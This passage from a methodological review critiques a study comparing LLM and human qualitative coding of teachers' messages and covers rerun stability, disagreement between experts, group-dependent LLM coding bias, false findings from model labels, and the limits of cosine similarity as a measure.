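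Calibration may have caused some of the difference. The human coders had discussed borderline cases and written a protocol without the expert. In the password survey, a third coder who had only the codebook also disagreed with the pair who had negotiated it. The apparent bias may therefore be a rule that the team adopted but never put into the definitions. Agreement among the human coders would not reveal either a bias or a rule missing from the definitions, because they had all learned to code the same way.

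The results for individual codes are rather uncertain. The median code had only 18 contested cases, and a 61% endorsement rate from 18 cases has a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 83%. If those cases were split evenly between ones where only a human applied the code and ones where only a model did, a gap as large as the 31 points for "ELA Skills Development" would occur by chance about one time in four. Across the 57 codes with complete data, chance could produce a dozen or so gaps of that size. The 59-point gap for "Tiered Scaffolding" would be much harder to explain by chance.

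The expert also chose between whole sets of codes. For example, a model's set might contain "ELA Skills Development" and "Grading", while a human's set contains neither. If the expert prefers the model's set because of "Grading", the expert appears to endorse "ELA Skills Development" too.

Given these problems, the paper's advice on dividing coding between people and models is too strong. Liu and colleagues recommend replacing human coders with models for 12 codes on which the two seldom agreed, and say this would improve quality. For 16 others, they suggest accepting a model's codes when it reports high confidence. But they tested the confidence scores by checking agreement with the human coders, a standard that the rest of the study gives reason to doubt.

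### Reruns of the models

Four of the five models coded the messages a second time. Kappa between each model's two runs ranged from 0.871 to 0.995, and the share of messages with exactly the same codes ranged from 71.1% to 99.2%. Random variation between runs therefore can't explain most of the disagreement between models and people.

Liu and colleagues say that these results exceed the human baseline, but that baseline is a Jaccard similarity of 0.52 between different people. A kappa between two runs of one model is on a different scale, and it measures stability and is weak evidence of quality. Only one model was left out of the reruns, so they must have included at least one of Claude Haiku and GPT-4o. At least one model therefore had a kappa of 0.871 or more between its own runs, even though the expert preferred its coding to a person's less than 40% of the time.

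### The limits of one expert

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a different expert might have made different choices. *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) shows how much experts can differ. Four experts compared human and LLM codes for 24 segments of interviews with software engineers, also without knowing the source. They preferred the LLM's codes 61% of the time overall, but one expert chose the LLM in 20 of 23 cases and another in only 10 of 24. Krippendorff's alpha for the four sets of choices, calculated from the published table, is only about 0.12.

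A second education expert's judgments of the same pairs would show how much the 51.5% depends on one person's taste. The expert may also have preferred fuller sets of codes. The three most successful models used 1.64 to 2.10 codes per message, compared with 1.52 for the human coders, while GPT-4o left 41% of messages uncoded. But Claude Haiku used about as many codes as the human coders and still did badly, so the number of codes can't be the whole explanation.

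The study also covers only one codebook and one kind of text. Two of its seven authors work for the company Colleague AI. The paper doesn't name the platform that supplied the messages, so readers can't tell whether the company has a direct interest in the result.

Despite these limits, the study gives good reason to doubt that agreement with human coders measures quality. The models had low agreement with the human coders, but the expert did not find their coding worse. On some codes, the human coders agreed fairly well with each other on a reading that the expert usually rejected.

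### How coding errors affect later analysis

An expert who compares codings one message at a time may not notice errors that affect some groups of participants more than others. Those errors matter when researchers count codes or compare groups.

Suppose a researcher interviews 500 refugees and 500 local residents, and a code truly applies to 20% of each group's interviews. An LLM codes the residents' interviews without error. It also finds every refugee interview where the code applies, but wrongly applies the code to 10% of the others. Its coding is 96% accurate overall, and its kappa with the correct codes is 0.88. But the code appears in 28% of the refugees' interviews and 20% of the residents', a statistically significant difference (p of about 0.003) caused entirely by the LLM's errors. If those 40 errors had been split equally between the groups, the code would have appeared equally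 often in both.

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) found errors of this kind in LLM coding of interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about hopes for their children. Sociologists had coded 789 of the 2,407 interviews. GPT-3.5 reached an average F1 of 0.414 against their codes, compared with 0.542 for small classifiers trained on part of the sociologists' coding. The sociologists coded secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, while GPT-3.5 coded them about 3 times as often.

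For many of the 19 codes, the LLMs' errors were related to characteristics of the interviewees, such as refugee status or education. With the small classifiers, this happened for only one code. GPT-3.5's codes suggested that parents were more likely to have low educational ambitions when their eldest child was a boy, but the sociologists' codes gave no evidence of this. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so current models may well make fewer of these mistakes. In the journal version, Ashwin and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion and still recommend training a small model on expert coding.

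Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied the problem on a larger scale in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science research, then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with human labels and once with a model's labels. With labels from GPT-4o, the strongest model they used, the tests found a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. The tests missed 32% of the differences that the human labels showed and reversed another 4%. The overall risk of a wrong conclusion, which weights hypotheses with and without a real difference equally, was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest.

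In one task, some labels were accurate, with an F1 of 0.93, but still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Baumann and colleagues also found no significant correlation between a task's risk and Krippendorff's alpha among its human annotators. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because they had removed texts on which annotators disagreed. Most tasks with a known alpha therefore had a value of 1, which left little variation to correlate with risk.

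Both teams treat human labels as correct, an assumption that Liu and colleagues challenge. If the human coders shared a bias, some of the "wrong" conclusions might be right. But Baumann and colleagues also found that models and prompts contradicted one another. For 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68% of the differences found in the human labels, at least one combination produced a significant difference in the opposite direction. Two opposite results can't both be right, even if the human labels are wrong. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt, so their study does not show how much another prompt would change the results.

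A researcher can reduce the risk by having people code a random sample of the data. When Baumann and colleagues used just 100 human labels and no model labels, about 10% of tests found a difference that wasn't there, compared with 30% or more when they mixed human and model labels without correction. Statistical corrections for the model's errors also reduced false findings, but made the tests miss many more real differences. A researcher comparing groups should check the model's errors separately in each group, because a single kappa for the whole dataset would hide the difference between refugees and residents in the example above.

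### Why these results do not favour cosine similarity

Cosine similarity between human and model codes is a more forgiving measure than agreement, but it can also be misleading because it still takes the human codes as the standard. If the human coders share a bias, a model that repeats it will score higher than one that codes as an independent expert would.

Comparing codebooks would not help either. All the coders used the same codebook, as in the constructed dataset, so the cosine similarity is 1 even between Claude Opus and GPT-4o, which the expert ranked highest and lowest.

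Comparing the codes on each message would show some differences, but it would also give partial credit for labels with similar wording. One difficulty in applying "Generate Summative Assessments" is telling a final test from a formative one, which checks progress during a course. If a person labels a request "formative assessment" and a model labels it "summative assessment", an embedding model would probably give the labels a high similarity because they share a topic and half their words, even though the coder had to recognise the difference between them.

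Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues (2025), in *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding*, compared codes from six small open-weight models with reference codes that human coders had agreed on. The best versions of the six models had almost the same embedding-based BERTScore, from 0.751 to 0.766. Three experts also rated codes for 15 sentences and tended to prefer the models' codes on easy sentences and human codes on difficult ones. An average similarity score can't show this difference.

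One of the easy sentences was "I can ask the voice assistant what the weather is like." The reference code was "weather". The models produced codes such as "weather forecast", while the human coders wrote "functional usage", "device feature" and "voice command". The models' codes are closer to the reference in wording, but an HCI researcher who wants to know how people use voice assistants might find "voice command" more useful than "weather". Parfenova and colleagues accept that BERTScore may not capture the quality of interpretive coding.

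Researchers could use the expert's choices in the teacher study to test cosine similarity directly. For each comparison between a person and a model, they could measure the cosine similarity between each set of codes and another human coder's set, then check whether the expert usually preferred the more similar one. The same test with Jaccard similarity would show whether embeddings add anything to a simple count of shared codes.
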